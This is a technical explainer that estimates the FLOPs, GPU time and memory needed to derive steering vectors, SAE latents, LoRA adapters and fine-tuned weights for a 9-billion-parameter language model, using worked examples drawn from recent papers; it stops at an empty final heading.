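# The up-front compute cost of steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and fine-tuning

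## The methods and how their computation is counted

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers and researchers often want to change how a finished model responds, for instance to make it refuse certain requests or keep to a certain tone. They can write a prompt, which needs almost no computation in advance, or derive a behavior control, meaning any object (a vector, a dictionary feature, an adapter, a new set of weights) that changes how the model responds. Deriving a control takes computation before it can be used. This up-front computation includes generating example texts and searching for good settings, and it ranges from about a second on one graphics processor (GPU) to thousands of accelerator-hours.

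### Layers, activations and five controls

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by large matrices of learned numbers, called weights, and mixes in information from earlier tokens through attention. The list a layer produces for one token is called an activation, and its length is d. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 42 layers, d = 3,584 and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens.

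A steering vector is a list of d numbers that the user adds to the activations at a chosen layer. To compute a difference-in-means vector, a researcher runs the model on texts that show a behavior and texts that lack it, averages the activations within each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Steering then changes each activation h to h + αv, where v is the vector and α is the steering strength.

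A gradient-trained steering vector has the same form and use, but an optimizer finds it. With the vector in place, the training program repeatedly computes the probability the model assigns to a set of example responses and adjusts the vector's d numbers to raise it. The model's weights stay frozen.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a direction that can serve as a steering vector. Training an SAE requires no list of behaviors, so someone must then work out what the latents represent and pick one that fits the desired behavior.

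Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. Full fine-tuning continues training every weight on the example texts and produces a complete new copy of the model.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares all five methods on Gemma 2 models using the same kind of training data, and the definitions here follow that paper.

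### Two, four or six FLOPs per parameter

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication. Running a model on text is called a forward pass. Nearly all of its computation is multiplying activations by weight matrices, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOPs per token, or about 2NT for T tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this rule in the form that practitioners still use.

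Training adds a backward pass. It starts from the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the desired output, and works back through the layers to compute how the loss would change with each activation and each weight. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, breaks the count down for a single matrix W with n rows and n columns, which turns an input x into an output y = Wx:

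- The forward pass computes Wx, at n² multiply-add pairs.
- The backward pass multiplies the transpose of W by the gradient for y. This gives the gradient for x, which the layers below need, and takes another n² pairs.
- The backward pass also multiplies x by the gradient for y, entry by entry. This gives the gradient for W, which the optimizer needs to change the weights, and again takes n² pairs.

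Across the whole model, computing the gradients of activations and the gradients of weights takes about 2N FLOPs per token each. The backward pass therefore takes 4N, and ordinary training, which includes the forward pass, takes 6N. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, derives the same totals. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to calculate that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes 2.43 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is 6N multiplied by the number of tokens in three passes over 46,000 responses of 4,200 tokens each.

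Some behavior controls leave the model's weights frozen, so training them requires only part of the backward pass. A gradient-trained steering vector needs the gradients of activations, which carry the error signal from the output back to the vector's layer, but not the gradients of the weights. Training it therefore takes at most 4N FLOPs per token, with 2N for the forward pass and up to 2N for the activation gradients. In the literature, 4N often means the full backward pass of ordinary training instead. From here on, "the 4N rule" means a forward pass plus activation gradients with frozen weights.

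Generating text with a model also takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters in the model that generates it. Limozin and colleagues therefore count 8N operations for each token that their model generates and then trains on. An estimate that starts from finished example texts omits the 2N for generating them.

### What the rules leave out

Attention compares each token with the tokens before it, so the compute it needs per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues estimate this extra forward-pass compute as 2 × layers × context length × d, and they drop it when the context is much shorter than 12d. For Gemma 2 9B, 12d is about 43,000 tokens. On a text of 200 tokens, the formula adds 0.06 billion FLOPs per token to a base of roughly 17 billion, or less than half a percent. At 8,192 tokens, the longest context the model accepts, it adds about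 15 percent. The actual increase is a little smaller because every other layer attends to only the last 4,096 tokens. The simple rules are therefore accurate enough for short example texts, but long documents and long reasoning traces need the correction.

Embeddings need more care because a parameter count may or may not include them. The embedding table holds d numbers for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Reading a row from it takes almost no computation, but computing output probabilities requires multiplying the last activation by a table of the same size, which takes 2Vd FLOPs per token. Gemma 2 9B uses a single table for both steps. That table has 0.92 billion parameters, and the rest of the model has 8.32 billion. A forward pass therefore takes about 18.5 billion FLOPs per token if it computes output probabilities, and 16.6 billion if it skips the output table. Rounding N to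 9 billion gives 18 billion, which is close enough to either for planning.

The embedding table makes up a larger share of the parameters in smaller models. It accounts for 23 percent of the parameters of Gemma 2 2B, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring embeddings biases estimates for small models. The paper's approximation for models of fixed proportions is 2N(1 + σ₁c/N^(1/3) + σ₂V/N^(2/3)), where c is the context length and σ₁ and σ₂ are constants set by the model's shape. Both corrections shrink relative to 2N as the model grows, so leaving them out causes a larger relative error in small models.

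Looking up N is also safer than deriving it from the model's dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues give N ≈ 12 × layers × d² for a standard design. For Gemma 2 9B, this formula yields 6.5 billion, more than a fifth below the published non-embedding count, because the model's feed-forward blocks are larger than those in the standard design.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. In the rules, N therefore counts only the active parameters, the ones a token passes through. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in Thinking Machines' experiments, has about 30 billion parameters but only about 3 billion active ones, so a forward pass takes around 6 billion FLOPs per token instead of 60 billion. All 30 billion parameters must still be held in memory.

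### The running example and the step to GPU-hours

The rest of the comparison uses one example, a model with 9 billion parameters and the shape of Gemma 2 9B. The goal is to control one behavior by intervening at layer 20. Wu and colleagues steered this model at the same layer, and so did Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Steering Vector*. The data are 144 example texts, the number Wu and colleagues used per concept, half with the behavior and half without. At an assumed 200 tokens per text, T = 28,800. This length is on the high side, since training texts for this model and layer in *AXBENCH* averaged 118 tokens (17 of instruction and 101 of response). At that average, T would be about 17,000, and every cost proportional to T would be about 40 percent lower.

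Turning FLOPs into time requires a speed. Manufacturers quote a peak number of FLOPs per second for each GPU, and real programs fall short of it because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory or for other GPUs to finish. Hardware utilization is the fraction of the peak that goes into the FLOPs counted above:

GPU-hours = FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

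The running example assumes a round figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second on one GPU, which is what a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ would deliver at 40 percent utilization. At that speed, one GPU performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOPs in an hour. Figures for the running example are labeled "own estimate" because they are calculated from these assumptions and have not been timed.

| Work on all 28,800 tokens, full depth of the model | Rule | FLOPs (own estimate) | Time on one GPU (own estimate) |
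|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2NT | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 seconds |
| Forward pass and activation gradients | 4NT | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 seconds |
| Ordinary training, one pass over the texts | 6NT | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 3.9 seconds |

Loading the model from disk can take longer than any of these passes. By comparison, the Gemma Team trained the 9B model on 8 trillion tokens, which by the 6N rule took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 300,000 GPU-hours at the assumed speed (own estimate, excluding the larger model that served as its teacher). The methods differ in how many times they repeat such a pass and on how much text.

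Utilization is the quantity in the conversion most likely to be wrong. A job that feeds the GPU a few short texts at a time leaves much of it idle, and generating text lowers utilization further. A model reads a whole prompt in one pass through its layers, but each token it writes takes another pass that cannot begin until the previous one ends (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Reading 100 tokens and writing 100 tokens take about the same number of FLOPs, but writing takes far longer unless the GPU works on many texts at once. It is therefore best to record FLOPs and the assumed speed separately. If the true speed is a quarter of the assumed speed, the time estimates quadruple but the FLOP counts stay the same.

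### When memory decides

A job that needs few FLOPs can still need more memory than the available hardware has. Storing 9 billion weights at two bytes each takes 18 GB (own estimate), and computing a difference-in-means vector takes little more than that. Full fine-tuning takes much more because, as Thinking Machines explains, training usually has to store a gradient and the optimizer's running averages, or moments, for every weight, often at higher precision than the weights themselves. With four bytes for each gradient and for each of two moments, the total for the running example is 126 GB (own estimate). That is too much for a single GPU with 80 GB, even though a pass over the data would take about four seconds of arithmetic.

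Activations also take up memory during training. A forward pass can discard most of them as it goes, but a backward pass needs many of them again, so training must store or recompute them. This also applies to gradient-trained steering vectors and LoRA, although neither method requires storing gradients and optimizer moments for the frozen weights. Activation memory grows with the number of tokens in a batch, and smaller batches reduce it at some loss of hardware utilization.

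Thinking Machines says full fine-tuning usually requires about ten times as many accelerators as generating text with the same model. Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and only for 20 of their 500 concepts, citing limited resources. Engineers can work around the limit by spreading the data over several GPUs or by moving the optimizer's share into ordinary computer memory, but these workarounds carry risks. Limozin and colleagues traced poor fine-tuning results in several published comparisons to a fault in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When the optimizer was moved off the GPU, DeepSpeed used only the first portion of each batch, without warning. Fixing that fault alone raised their average benchmark score from 48.3 to 53.4.

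### Costs paid once and costs paid for each behavior

The up-front computation of any method for k behaviors is F + kc, where F is the computation done once and c is the computation each behavior adds. The methods differ more in how they divide computation between F and c than in how much they use per token.

| Control | Paid once (F) | Paid for each behavior (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | Forward passes on texts without the behavior, if several behaviors share them | Forward passes on texts with the behavior |
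| Gradient-trained steering vector | Little | Repeated passes at up to 4N per token |
| SAE latent | Activation collection, SAE training, labeling | Selecting a latent |
| LoRA | Little | Training the adapter |
| Full fine-tuning | Little | Repeated passes at 6N per token |

The search for settings can be done once for all concepts or repeated for each one. Wu and colleagues tuned learning rates and similar settings on 10 concepts and reused them for all 500, but chose the steering strength separately for each concept. They also generated a single set of 216 example texts without the concept being studied and shared it across all 500, because these texts did not depend on the concept. With another 72 examples for each concept, the training data came to 36,216 examples. Separate sets of 144 for each concept would have required 72,000.

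Like an SAE, the steering network of Jin and colleagues has a large F, because it is trained up front on some 16,000 concepts. It then accepts a new concept as a phrase in plain English, with no further training. Supervised methods such as difference-in-means have a small F. Wu and colleagues point out that these methods require a developer to know the concept in advance, but allow new concepts to be added at any time without retraining anything.

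Whether F includes compute that someone else has already used depends on the purpose of the estimate. Google DeepMind has published SAEs for the Gemma 2 models under the name Gemma Scope, and a team that downloads one can enter zero for activation collection and SAE training in its own compute budget. A comparison of the methods must still count both steps, and so must a team whose model has no published SAE. A team can sometimes use SAEs from a closely related model. Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on the base model, because nobody had released any for the instruction-tuned version.

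## Extracting a difference-in-means vector with forward passes

Computing a difference-in-means vector takes only forward passes and averaging. If a team already has example texts, this method derives a control from them with the least computation. Producing the texts can take far more computation than the forward passes, so an estimate needs to cover both.

### The procedure

1. Obtain one set of texts with the behavior and one set without it.
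2. Run the model on every text.
3. Add up the activations at the chosen layer and token positions, with a separate sum and count for each set.
4. Divide each sum by its count, and subtract the average without the behavior from the average with it.

Wu and colleagues average over every token:

v = (1/|H⁺|) Σ h⁺ − (1/|H⁻|) Σ h⁻

Here H⁺ holds the activations of all tokens in the texts with the behavior, and H⁻ holds those from the texts without it. Other papers use different token positions or weights. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses only the answer letter at the end of each text. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which applies the method to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averages within each response and then across responses, so long and short responses count equally.

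These choices barely affect the cost. The last token's activation depends on all the tokens before it through attention, so the model must process the whole text even if the program reads only one position. T in the cost formula is therefore the full length of the texts.

The procedure needs no gradients because the formula contains no loss to minimize. It also doesn't need to store activations, because the program can add each text's activations to the running sums and then discard them. For all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, two sums per layer occupy about 1.2 MB at four bytes per number. Storing every token's activation at every layer would take 8.7 GB for the 28,800 tokens of the running example, even at two bytes per number (own estimates).

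Some pipelines store every token's activations anyway. *Neural Transparency* caches them at every layer for 400 responses, then drops the responses whose scores show that the model did not follow its instructions. With the dimensions of the running example and 200 tokens per response, that cache would take 24 GB, more than the model's weights (own estimate). Storing one average per response and layer would allow the same filtering with about 240 MB.

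### The cost of the passes

The forward passes take 2NT FLOPs. For the running example, this is 5.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or 1.3 seconds, as calculated earlier. This method does not need the output table, and skipping it lowers the total to 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs (own estimate).

If only one layer's activations are needed, the pass can stop at that layer, because later layers don't affect earlier activations. Stopping after layer 20 of 42 takes about 7.9 billion FLOPs per token, for a total of 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or 0.6 seconds (own estimate). This is slightly less than half the compute of the full pass.

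If the best layer is not yet known, a single full pass over the texts yields a candidate vector for every layer. Adding one token's activations to the sums for all 42 layers takes about 150,000 additions, compared with about 18 billion FLOPs for that token's forward pass. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) uses this approach on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions at each layer: an average over the prompt, an average over the response, and the last prompt token alone. On a 42-layer model, that would give 126 candidates from the same passes. Testing the candidates takes additional compute, which is counted as part of the search for settings.

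A program that reruns the full model for each layer does the same work 42 times. In the running example, it would use 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and take 55 seconds (own estimate). A budget that multiplies 2NT by the number of layers overstates the compute needed by a factor of 42.

The number of texts can also be much smaller than 144. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) extracted vectors for simple word tasks from 15 prompts with worked examples and 15 without. Assuming 50 tokens per prompt, the extraction would take less than a tenth of a second on the running example's model (own estimate). Vectors for forming the past tense reached 82 to 98 percent accuracy across six models, but accuracy for naming a word's category ranged from 9 percent on one model to 90 percent on another. Thirty prompts can therefore be enough for a narrow task, but the vector needs testing on each model.

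### Principal-component variants

Some methods run the same passes but replace the subtraction with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The simplest variant that Wu and colleagues tested centers the activations from the texts with the behavior and takes their main direction of variation. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies PCA to differences between pairs of activations. Wu and colleagues formed the pairs at random and scaled each difference to length one. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that wraps each text in a question about how much of the concept it contains and reads the last token. The wrapper adds a few tokens to every text.

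PCA adds little arithmetic. Building its d × d matrix takes about 2d² FLOPs per activation, and decomposing the matrix takes a small multiple of d³. In the running example, the two steps together take a few tenths of a percent as many FLOPs as the forward passes for one layer, and about 10% as many for all 42 layers (own estimates). The two steps can still take noticeable time on an ordinary processor. In *AXBENCH*, neither variant steered as well as the plain difference in means.

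### Contrastive activation addition and why real runs take minutes

Contrastive activation addition, developed by Panickssery and colleagues (often cited in later papers as Rimsky et al.), set the pattern for extracting steering vectors with little compute. An earlier method, activation addition, took the difference between the activations of a single pair of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues used 290 to 1,000 pairs per behavior to reduce the noise in the vector.

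Each pair consists of two prompts with the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. Because the prompts differ only in that letter, most other influences on the activations cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The method averages the differences within each pair, which equals the difference between the two average activations, so it only needs to keep a running sum of the activations for each type of answer.

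The researchers supply the answers, so the steered model generates no text during extraction. Panickssery and colleagues used existing question sets from Anthropic for five of the seven behaviors and had GPT-4 write the questions for the other two, hallucination and refusal.

Extraction took about five minutes per behavior on one NVIDIA L40 GPU, but the arithmetic accounts for only a small part of that time. Running 2,000 prompts of an assumed 100 tokens each through a 7-billion-parameter model requires 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which would take 7 seconds at the speed assumed for the running example and 70 seconds at a tenth of that speed (own estimates).

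Loading the model and running small batches probably account for much of the rest. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 GB, and reading it from a disk that delivers half a gigabyte per second takes 28 seconds. Each pass also has a fixed overhead, because the GPU must start hundreds of operations and read every weight from memory. If a program runs prompts one at a time and each takes a tenth of a second, 2,000 prompts take more than three minutes (own estimates). Larger batches would remove most of this overhead. Processing each question once and reusing the intermediate results for both answer letters would nearly halve the arithmetic.

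Panickssery and colleagues compare these five minutes with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, which took ten minutes on two L40s, or four times as many GPU-minutes. The FLOP rules give a ratio of only 1.5, because extraction runs two prompts per question at 2N per token and fine-tuning runs one at 6N. Memory and overhead probably explain much of the remaining difference, so the timings are weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on a larger or better-optimized setup.

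### The cost of writing the texts

When no suitable texts exist, a model usually has to write them, which takes extra compute. In *AXBENCH*, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini writes the texts that contain the concept. Wu and colleagues report a price of under $0.00006 per example, or about $0.008 for the 144 examples of one concept. The model to be steered writes the shared texts, which don't contain the concept. Generating the 216 shared texts at 101 tokens each takes about 22,000 tokens, or 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs on the 9-billion-parameter model (own estimate).

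The texts cost less than a cent per concept, and the extraction costs even less. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 1.3 seconds of forward passes cost about $0.0007, less than a tenth of the price of the texts (own estimate). The price of the texts does not convert into FLOPs without a parameter count for gpt-4o-mini, so a compute budget should list purchased text separately.

Researchers can also build the contrast from the model's own decisions without generating any text. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using a card game in which each extra card brings more reward and more risk. They split the game situations into two groups by the number of cards they expected the model to turn over, then subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. The split requires the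 model's answer probabilities, so each forward pass must run through every layer, and the program must keep one activation per situation until it assigns that situation to a group.

Vectors from this method and a close variant changed behavior in all 16 combinations of method, model and task. They took little compute to extract, but they were closely tied to the task that produced them, and on a second risk game they retained only 7 percent of their effect.

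### Persona vectors

The persona-vector method of Chen and colleagues (2025) derives a vector for a character trait from the steered model's own responses. As Kocielnik and colleagues describe the pipeline, a frontier model first writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question). One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its opposite. The frontier model also writes a scoring guide and 40 questions, half for extraction and half for evaluation. The steered model then answers each extraction question ten times under each system prompt. Another language model judges the responses, and the pipeline keeps only those that match their prompt.

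Ten system prompts, 20 questions and ten samples make 2,000 responses per trait. At an assumed 200 tokens each, the steered model generates 400,000 tokens. Three costs follow for the running example's model (own estimates):

- Generating the responses takes 7.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. That is 18 seconds at the assumed speed and three minutes at a tenth of it, which is more realistic for generation.
- Extraction may need a second pass, because software built for fast generation often returns only the text. *Persona Matters* runs such a pass over each prompt and response. With 100 tokens of prompt per response and no rejections, this adds 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.
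- Judging takes another 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs if the judge is as large as the steered model and processes 500 tokens per response, including the scoring guide.

The total is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, 70 times the compute needed for the forward passes over 144 finished texts. Rejected responses add to this total. If the judge rejects half, the model must generate two responses for every one that enters the average.

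The number of responses and the limit on their length determine most of the compute needed for generation, and both vary widely between studies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 100 prompts per persona with ten responses each, but limits each response to 64 tokens. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses three responses per question but allows 1,000 tokens for each. Its 40 questions can therefore produce up to 120,000 tokens, not counting any repetition under different system prompts.

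Kocielnik and colleagues used five fixed prompt templates for each side of the contrast, 12 fixed questions, one 160-token response per combination and no judge. Their version needs about a twentieth of the tokens assumed above for the original pipeline, but without a judge, the average included responses in which the model declined to play the persona and said that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. The fixed questions, written for other personality traits, also mixed risk-taking with a lack of planning.

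At the other end of the range, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the same prompt-writing method for 240 traits, with 2,400 responses for each side of each trait.

| Source of the texts | Generated responses per behavior | Tokens per response | Generated tokens per behavior | FLOPs to generate them with a 9-billion-parameter model (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues, existing question sets | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
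| Wu and colleagues, texts with the concept only | 72 | 101 on average | 7,300 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, cheaper persona version | 120 | up to 160 | up to 19,200 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* | 1,000 | up to 64 | up to 64,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Chen and colleagues, original persona pipeline | 2,000 | 200 (assumed) | 400,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| *The Assistant Axis* | 4,800 | 200 (assumed) | 960,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

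*The Assistant Axis* has about 1.15 million responses across its 240 traits. Generating them with the running example's model would take 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 2.9 GPU-hours at the assumed speed and 29 at a tenth of that speed (own estimate). The project then kept only traits for which at least ten pairs of system prompts produced clearly different scores, so the total compute also includes generating responses for any traits it dropped.

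## Training a steering vector by gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts a steering vector based on how the model responds with the vector in place, which takes repeated forward and backward passes. A difference-in-means vector is computed from average activations, without measuring that response.

### The procedure

1. Collect prompts with responses that show the behavior.
2. Freeze the model's weights and fill the vector v with small random numbers.
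3. Run the model on a batch of prompts and responses, adding αv to the activations at layer l.
4. Compute a loss from the probabilities the model assigns to the response tokens.
5. Work back from the loss to layer l to get the gradient for v.
6. Let the optimizer update v, and return to step 3 with the next batch.

The simplest choice in step 4 is the language-modeling loss:

Loss(v) = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h ← h + αv)

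Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the desired response, and the sum covers only the response tokens. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains vectors with this loss, using 72 responses per concept. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a network that generates steering vectors.

How α is set barely changes the amount of computation but can determine whether the vector works. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, Bao and colleagues report a steering score of 0.024 out of 2 for vectors trained with α fixed at 1. The score is 0.788 when α varies during training and the user picks the best value for each vector afterwards. Their own method scores 0.821 by training α together with v, which adds one trainable number to the 3,584 in v.

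### Why training 3,584 numbers is not nearly free

The last step of the gradient calculation takes little compute. The program adds αv at every token, so the gradient for v is α times the sum, over all tokens, of the loss gradients for the layer-l activations. Summing them takes d additions per token, and updating the vector takes tens of thousands of operations per batch.

The expensive part is obtaining those activation gradients. The loss depends on the layer-20 activations only through layers 21 to 42 and the output table, so the program must carry the error signal back through all of them. Suppose that the model's N parameters are spread evenly over L layers:

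- The forward pass runs through all L layers and takes 2N FLOPs per token.
- Computing activation gradients takes 2N/L per layer, and the program does this for the L − l layers above the vector.
- Weight gradients add nothing, because the weights are frozen.

The cost per token is therefore

2N + 2N(1 − l/L)

Training a steering vector takes almost 4N FLOPs per token if the vector is near the input and 2N if it is at the last layer. At layer 20 of 42, it takes 3.05N, or 27 billion FLOPs per token for the running example. Ordinary training takes 6N, so training 3,584 parameters instead of 9 billion only halves the arithmetic.

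The formula slightly underestimates the compute for Gemma 2 9B because the model's large output table comes after every layer. Counting the table separately raises the figure by about 6 percent (own estimate). Moving the vector from layer 10 to layer 30 has a larger effect, lowering the compute from 3.52N to 2.57N.

Adding the vector at fewer tokens does not shorten the backward pass. Bao and colleagues found that intervening on only four prompt tokens can steer a model well, but the response tokens attend to those four, so the gradient must still be backpropagated from the response through every layer above the vector.

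If a program accidentally leaves the model's weights marked as trainable, the training library computes a gradient for every weight, even if the optimizer updates only v. This raises the compute to 6N FLOPs per token and adds at least 18 GB of gradients in the running example (own estimate).

### The running example

One pass (epoch) over all 28,800 tokens takes 7.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Ten epochs take 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which is 20 seconds at the assumed speed (own estimates). This is about 15 times the compute of the full forward pass for a difference-in-means vector, and nearly 35 times that of a pass that stops at layer 20. Most of the increase comes from the ten repetitions, and the backward pass contributes a factor of about 1.5.

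This total is for a loss that uses all 144 texts. A plain language-modeling loss needs only the 72 that show the behavior, which halves the compute.

The vector takes effect only after layer 20, so layers 1 to 20 produce the same activations in every epoch. A program can compute them once, store them in about 200 MB, and start each later pass at layer 21. Over ten epochs, this avoids 28 percent of the arithmetic (own estimates).

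### What preference losses add

A language-modeling loss rewards the desired response without considering alternatives. A preference loss compares it with a response to the same prompt that lacks the behavior. Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this loss for each pair:

−log σ( sβ [ log P(y⁺ | x; sv)/P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x; sv)/P(y⁻ | x) ] )

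Here y⁺ is the response with the behavior, y⁻ is the one without it, β is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sign s is +1 or −1 at random. Training adds the vector and favors y⁺ when s is +1, and subtracts the vector and favors y⁻ when s is −1. This trains the same vector to strengthen the behavior when added and suppress it when subtracted.

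BiPO's loss requires the steered model to process both responses, which doubles the number of training tokens compared with using y⁺ alone. It also requires the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to both responses, which take 2N per token to compute. These probabilities don't change during training, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. Recomputing them every epoch raises the ten-epoch total by more than half.

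Other preference losses avoid the unsteered pass. Bao and colleagues test one called SimPO, which compares the two responses under the steered model only. For vectors applied to the full text of Gemma 2 9B, the preference loss scored 0.892, against 0.788 for the language-modeling loss. Both figures are for vectors whose strength was chosen after training. For the preference loss, gpt-4o-mini also had to generate a response without the concept for each of the 72 prompts.

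| Training run for the running example, ten epochs | FLOPs (own estimate) | Time on one GPU (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-modeling loss, 72 texts with the behavior | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 10 seconds |
| Any loss that processes all 144 texts once per epoch | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 20 seconds |
| The same, with layer-20 activations stored after the first pass | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 14 seconds |
| BiPO on 72 pairs, unsteered probabilities computed once | 8.4 × 10¹⁵ | 21 seconds |
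| BiPO on 72 pairs, unsteered probabilities recomputed every epoch | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 33 seconds |

### ReFT-r1

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains small modules that edit activations while the model's weights stay frozen. Its rank-1 form, ReFT-r1, comes from *AXBENCH* and learns one vector w that both detects a concept and steers toward it. For each token, the program computes a reading

a = max(0, h · w)

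which is large when the activation h points in the direction of w. To steer, the program averages the k largest readings in a text and adds w multiplied by that average.

Training minimizes the language-modeling loss plus λ times a penalty on the size of the readings. A top-k rule selects which readings enter the penalty. Computing a reading takes about 2d FLOPs, or 7,000 per token, which is negligible compared with 27 billion. After training, ReFT-r1 requires another set of forward passes to measure how strongly each concept's readings respond, which determines the steering strength. For 28,800 tokens, these passes add at most 1.3 seconds (own estimate).

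Sun and colleagues say that ReFT-r1's joint loss uses texts with and without the concept, whereas Jin and colleagues list the method as trained only on texts with it. If there are equal numbers of each, including the texts without the concept doubles the training compute.

Sun and colleagues calculated that training one ReFT-r1 vector takes 666 ± 21 teraFLOPs (6.66 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs), averaged over five random seeds. They used this figure as a baseline for their own network and calculated it with ten concepts and *AXBENCH*'s default settings. They trained their network until its loss on held-out prompts matched ReFT-r1's best average loss. They do not give a stopping rule for ReFT-r1 itself, so the figure could cover a full default run or only the part up to the best loss.

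They also do not name the model behind the figure, but the compute formula suggests it was Gemma 2 2B. That model has 2.6 billion parameters, so with a vector at layer 20 of 26, each token takes about 6.4 billion FLOPs. The reported total then covers about 104,000 tokens, or 12 epochs over 72 texts of 118 tokens each. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it would cover fewer than three epochs (own estimates).

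If the smaller model is the right one, the figure is also consistent with the running example. The running example's total is 12 times higher because it uses a larger model (a factor of 4.3) and processes more tokens (a factor of 2.8). At the assumed speed, 666 teraFLOPs take 1.7 seconds (own estimate).

### Optimizer memory and activation memory

Freezing the model's weights reduces memory use more than it reduces computation. For a steering vector of 3,584 numbers, the gradient and the optimizer's two moments take up 43 KB at four bytes per number. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights requires 108 GB for the same quantities (own estimates).

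Activations still take up most of the memory beyond the 18 GB of weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer above the vector, but the program can discard those from the layers below, because no gradient goes there. If the program keeps the equivalent of 20 lists of length d per layer and token, 22 layers take about 3 MB per token, so a batch of eight 200-token texts takes 5 GB. The scores for all 256,128 vocabulary entries add 1.6 GB at four bytes each, and their gradients can take as much again (own estimates).

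When memory is limited, gradient checkpointing stores only a few activations and recomputes the others during the backward pass. This repeats the forward pass through the layers above the vector, which raises the compute per token to 2N + 4N(1 − l/L). In the running example, compute per token rises from 3.05N to 4.1N, and ten epochs take 27 seconds instead of 20 (own estimates).

### A measured run on an 8-billion-parameter model

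Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report training times for a related method in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*. They trained one module to control three attributes of Llama-3-8B, with 500 examples per attribute, a batch size of four and ten epochs. With gradient checkpointing on, the 3,750 steps took 0.45 seconds each on a single NVIDIA V100 (an older data-center GPU with 32 GB of memory), for a total of 0.47 GPU-hours.

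The module is larger than a steering vector because it edits activations along eight learned directions and uses a small extra network to set the strength of each, but its size has little effect on training time. A simpler eight-direction method without the extra network took 0.42 seconds per step, or 0.44 GPU-hours in total. A single vector trained at the same layer on the same data should take about as long, because nearly all the computation is in running the 8-billion-parameter model forward and backward.

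The 0.47 GPU-hours don't include the stage before training, in which the method collects activations and uses them to find directions shared by the attributes and directions specific to each. With 1,000 examples per attribute, Jiang and colleagues estimate that this stage takes 880 seconds, including 870 for forward passes. Adding it brings the total to about 0.71 GPU-hours, or 14 minutes per attribute.

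The forward passes in the collection stage take 0.29 seconds per example, while a training step, which includes a backward pass, takes 0.45 seconds for four examples, or 0.11 seconds each. Under the FLOP rules, a forward pass alone should take less time per example than a training step, so the collection code probably processes examples one at a time.

### Training on a single example

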